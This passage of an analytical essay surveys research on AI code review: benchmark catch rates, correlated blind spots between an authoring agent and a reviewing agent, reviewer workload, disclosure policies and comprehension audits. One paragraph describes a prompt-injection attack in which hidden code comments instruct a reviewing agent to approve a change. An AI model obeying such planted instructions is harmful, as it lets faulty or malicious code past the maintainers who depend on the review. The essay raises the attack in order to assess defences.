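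Their evidence of low-value comments is also weak. They counted a comment as useful "signal" if it contained a keyword for a problem such as a crash, a security hole or poor performance. In 60% of the 98 bot-only pull requests that developers closed, no more than 30% of the comments met this standard. But a comment like "this drops the last photo" has no such keyword and would probably count as noise. They also didn't score the merged pull requests, so we don't know whether those had better comments. In 36 of the 98, the bot was GitHub's security scanner, which *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* describes as rule-based rather than AI-powered.

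In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated reviewers' comments lead to fixes for problems that human reviewers had found. They took 234 comments that people had made on 184 pull requests and turned each into a test that fails on the submitted code and passes once the problem is fixed. Four tools then reviewed the same pull requests, and a coding agent revised the code using only one tool's comments at a time. Claude Code's comments led to revisions that passed 32.1% of the tests, the best result, and Codex's led to 20.1%, the worst. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one tool's comments led to a revision that passed.

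Human comments score 100% on this benchmark only because the tests came from them. A tool earns nothing for finding a fault that people missed, and it can fail for proposing a different fix. In one case, Claude Code and the human reviewer both noticed that a 200-character limit on a database field could cause trouble. Claude Code suggested a higher limit, but the reviewer had wanted a field type without one, so the test failed. When the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments, they judged 84% useful. The tools therefore score low mainly because they comment on different things than people do.

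The tools commented more than people did on unusual inputs and tests, and much less on design, documentation and maintainability. Their pass rates on maintainability concerns raised by people ranged from 7.9% to 27.0%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because such concerns often depend on a project's conventions. In one example, a reviewer asked for a check to be written the way it was elsewhere in the project, a convention that is hard to infer from the changed lines.

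Matching more human concerns also took many more comments. Claude Code wrote 1,336 comments to pass about 75 tests, and Codex wrote 324 to pass about 47. That is roughly 18 comments per matched concern for Claude Code and 7 for Codex, and someone also has to read the comments that don't match any concern.

Later results are better, but they vary a lot with the model. In November 2026, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best systems found only about a third of the known defects in 174 pull requests. The strongest model tested as a reviewer was GPT-5.2, which is old by now. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judges its automated reviewer by whether the comments seem sensible could easily fail to notice that it misses most defects.

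*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested newer models on 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Half were bugs that people had caught in review, and half were bugs that people had merged and fixed later. Counting only each reviewer's five most serious findings, the best agent caught 47.7% of the bugs with a model from February 2026 and 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. Stronger models have followed. The published rates for Opus 5 translate into these counts:

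| | Agent caught | Agent missed |
|---|---|---|
| People caught the bug before merging | 398 | 102 |
| People merged the bug and found it later | 321 | 179 |

The agent caught 64% of the bugs that got past the original human review (second row), which is the best evidence yet for Monperrus's position. But it missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught (first row), so a team that dropped human review would miss bugs that it now catches.

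Which loss is larger depends on the share of bugs that people miss in ordinary work, m, which can't be estimated from the benchmark because of its even split. Replacing people with the agent gains 0.642 × m and loses 0.204 × (1 − m), so the gain is larger once m exceeds about 24%. Nobody knows the true share, but with so many silent approvals, people would be doing well to miss only a quarter of the bugs. The best agents may therefore already catch more of the ordinary bugs in open-source code than the people they would replace, though using both would still catch more than using either alone.

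However, scores fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also did worse on large, mixed changes, and some relied on misleading pull request descriptions or code comments. The researchers excluded comments about style, tests and refactoring to focus on bugs, so the benchmark can't show whether newer models have improved on maintainability or design.

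It doesn't measure false alarms either. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises a test of twelve current models on hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 48 of them. If it also rejects 2% of the good changes, 72% of its rejections are right. At 59%, only 8% are right, and developers will learn to dismiss it as they dismissed Greenkeeper.

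### What if the author and the reviewer miss the same faults?

An automated reviewer's catch rate can be misleading when an agent also wrote the code. Suppose an agent working on the photo-gallery program makes 100 mistakes and finds 80 of them before it submits its changes. The reviewer also misses 20% of mistakes. If its misses are independent of the agent's, it catches 16 of the remaining 20, and 4 get past both (0.20 × 0.20 = 4%). If it misses the same kinds of mistakes as the agent, nearly all 20 get through.

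Most real cases probably fall in between. If each misses a share m of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that escapes both = m² + r·m·(1 − m)

With m at 20% and r at 0.5, 12% of the faults escape, three times as many as with independent reviewers. The reviewer's catch rate across all 100 faults is 80% in every case, so it can't be used to detect the problem. The bug benchmark has a similar limitation. Its tasks go back to 2015, long before coding agents, so a score of 71.9% is little guide to how many mistakes a reviewer would find in its own model's work.

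*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are likely to share blind spots because they share their architecture, training data and training rewards. It adds that without a written specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself, not against what anyone wanted. A maintainer who writes "every photo in the album must appear in the PDF" gives the reviewer a requirement that didn't come from the code's author.

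The coding agent and the bot that reviews its work often come from the same company. In the data behind *The Rise of AI Teammates*, which ends in June 2025, GitHub's review bot wrote 91.0% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests, and Cursor's bot wrote 53.8% of those on Cursor's. An agent and a review bot from the same company may use different models, but these teams were not choosing reviewers for their independence.

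Even two reviews by one model differ somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured an overlap of 52.2%, meaning about half of the distinct findings appeared in both reviews. At that rate, if each review lists ten problems, the second repeats about seven and adds three. But the paper cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, in which larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If this holds for code review, adding a reviewer model from another company will help less as models improve.

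Monperrus lists this problem among the open questions. He suggests having several different models review a change and requiring them to agree. That catches more faults but also rejects more good changes. If three reviewers each reject 10% of good changes at random, together they block 27% (1 − 0.9³). A reviewer may also damage code that was fine, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) judges reviewers by whether the final program is more correct, and counts the faults they fix separately from those they introduce.

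Independence is also the best argument for keeping a human reviewer. Suppose an agent leaves 20 faults in its code. A maintainer catches only 30% of faults, but his misses are unrelated to the agent's. An automated reviewer that misses the same faults as the agent leaves all 20, while the maintainer leaves 14. He can catch far fewer faults overall than the automated reviewer and still be more useful as the second reviewer. He loses some of this advantage if he reads the agent's explanation first and judges the code by it.

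Attackers can also create a blind spot on purpose. Monperrus warns that someone could hide instructions in a code comment that tell a reviewing agent to approve the change. A person would find such a comment very strange. Nobody has a complete defence against this attack, and a trick that works on one model may work on related models.

### Who pays for the review?

Agents make pull requests quick to write but not quick to review. In a survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. One respondent described a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining and testing that a submitter skips and a reviewer has to do instead.

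The bluntest response is to limit submissions, much as Dependabot's users capped its open pull requests. Of 171 usable proposals for a new team rule, 30 called for controls such as a maximum number of open AI-written pull requests per contributor. If fifteen changes arrive every week, a maintainer who has five hours a week and needs half an hour per change can read only ten, and will be 260 behind after a year unless they skim.

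But no study here shows that limits lead to more careful review, and limiting people does more harm than limiting a bot, because a rejected newcomer may never return, whereas Dependabot will offer a skipped update again. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Afroz and colleagues in which merge rates for one-time contributors fell 18% below what they would otherwise have been, as AI-generated contributions put projects under pressure. This suggests that limits would harm one-time contributors, though the figure doesn't isolate the effect of limits.

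Disclosure rules show when changes submitted from people's accounts were made with AI, much as Dependabot's account name shows where its pull requests came from. In one study that Rahman and colleagues summarise, 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects had a policy on AI, and 51% of those policies required disclosure. Another study found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure and richer review discussions, though projects that write policies may have been more careful to begin with.

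Disclosing that an agent wrote the code takes only a line of text, but it may make reviewers less willing to accept the code. In the survey, 52% of practitioners said they would probably accept a human-written refactoring without further explanation if it passed its tests, while only 20% said the same of an AI-written one. The order and wording of the questions probably widened the gap, but submitters who expect this treatment have a reason not to disclose. Rahman and colleagues consider disclosure too weak on its own. A maintainer who knows that an agent wrote the code still doesn't know whether anybody has checked it.

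Triage rules make the submitter do more work before a reviewer starts. Two thirds of the practitioners wanted AI-written changes to pass CI or tests before they would review them, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Google similarly kept warnings in code review only if they proved useful. The evidence for triage is what reviewers say they do, and nobody has measured whether triage helps them find more faults.

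Respondents generally thought stricter treatment was fair if it responded to missing effort, not just to the use of AI. If they suspected that a newcomer's pull request was low-effort, 56% would ask the contributor to show that they understood it, and only 13% would close a change that looked like unedited AI output. Written policies are harsher, and in a study of 281 of them, closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure. The difference may arise because projects under the most pressure are the ones that write such rules, or because people describe themselves as more patient than they are.

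Newcomers can lose out even when nobody closes their work. More than a quarter of the respondents who described how their communication had changed said it had become more transactional, with less teaching. The tests of effort may not keep working either, because an agent can also write the professional response to feedback that reviewers weigh much more heavily (82%) than an active GitHub profile (23%).

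Another option is to rotate reviewers. Like the proposal by Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues to alert more people when a build stays broken, rotation brings in someone who hasn't got used to the problem. It should help if reviewers relax out of habit, but not if they have too much to read. Bodkin and colleagues recommend it for auditors, but none of the studies here tests it on code reviewers. New reviewers also know the code less well. Someone new to the photo-gallery code, for example, won't know that it already has a function for resizing photos. Rotation also isn't possible in a project with only one maintainer.

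The seventh prediction was that teams would limit the volume of changes and add delay, mostly after an incident. The survey supports only part of this. Among 200 practitioners who described new habits, 45% mentioned controls on the size or number of changes, but 62.5% said they checked AI-written changes more thoroughly and 59.5% asked for a rationale or an accountable owner. Deliberate delay is rare outside dependency cooldowns, although 13% of all respondents said they now review AI-written changes last. The new habits seem to come from workload and doubts about ownership. The clearest example of a response to an incident is still Anthropic's decision to switch off internet access for its evaluations.

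The claim that reviewers check more thoroughly is hard to reconcile with the fall in comments per line. Reviewers may be running the code more and commenting less, or they may remember their most careful reviews best.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people's understanding of the code instead of having them read all of it. They designed the audits for leading AI companies, where some employees already worry about the loss of understanding. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

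An auditor picks a contribution, such as a new component or a finished experiment, and studies it. The people responsible get short notice of a meeting that might last up to ninety minutes. There they have to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it fails, without using AI to produce the answers. At least one of them must show adequate understanding of each important aspect. If the team fails the audit, nothing that depends on the contribution can be released until they put the failure right. An audit is therefore similar to a required check in CI, except that it tests the team's understanding.

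The appeal of the scheme is that it needs few audits. Suppose people don't understand 10% of contributions. The chance that a randomly chosen one passes is 0.9, so the chance that n of them all pass is 0.9ⁿ:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

At least 22 audits are needed for a 90% chance: 21 give 89.1%, and 22 give 90.2%. A 99% chance takes 44. These numbers are almost the same whether the company produces 1,000 contributions or 100,000, so the sample doesn't have to grow as agents produce more code, whereas ordinary review does.

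The calculation assumes that auditors choose at random and recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, because some people bluff well, the failure rate they can see is 5%. Twenty-two audits then have a 68% chance of finding a failure, and reaching a 90% chance takes 45 audits. Even if 22 audits find one failure, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 23%.

Audits can reveal a widespread problem, but they won't find every case. If a company has 1,000 contributions and people don't understand 100 of them, 22 random audits will find about two of those 100. The other 98 or so will remain unless the results lead people to change how they work. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to change how people work, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more. They have not yet piloted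 the audits.

The audits take a moderate amount of time for a large company but too much for most volunteers. If two auditors each spend an eight-hour day preparing and then meet three contributors for ninety minutes, an audit takes 23.5 hours of people's time, and 22 audits take 517 hours. A small project could instead pick one merged change a month and ask whoever submitted it to explain it on a call.

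Somebody has to know the program well enough to doubt an agent's explanation when it's wrong. Monperrus would probably ask why anyone needs to understand the code in advance if an agent can explain it on demand, but an explanation is enough only when the agent is right. Understanding doesn't guarantee good judgement, though, and a team can pass an audit by clearly explaining a bad design.

### Did the saved attention go to design?

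The sixth prediction was that developers would not automatically shift their freed attention to design. Monperrus expects them to become "specifiers and orchestrators" who state requirements precisely and judge the system as a whole. That division of labour would be sensible, since the tools Zhang and colleagues tested were weak on design.

A few developers say they already work this way. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 18 of the 200 practitioners who described new habits used AI to help with reviews. Some did so to leave people free for design, architecture and risk, and one runs a model first to catch common problems. These are reports of what people intend.

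In the one controlled experiment in this literature, however, automated reviews didn't free any attention to redirect. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* summarises the study, in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew their attention to particular places in the code. The number of minor problems they found rose, but the number of serious ones did not, and they didn't save any time.

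No study discussed here has shown reviewers spending more effort on design or requirements because an automated reviewer took over looking for bugs. The closest evidence is the planning that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues, but that planning may not be new.
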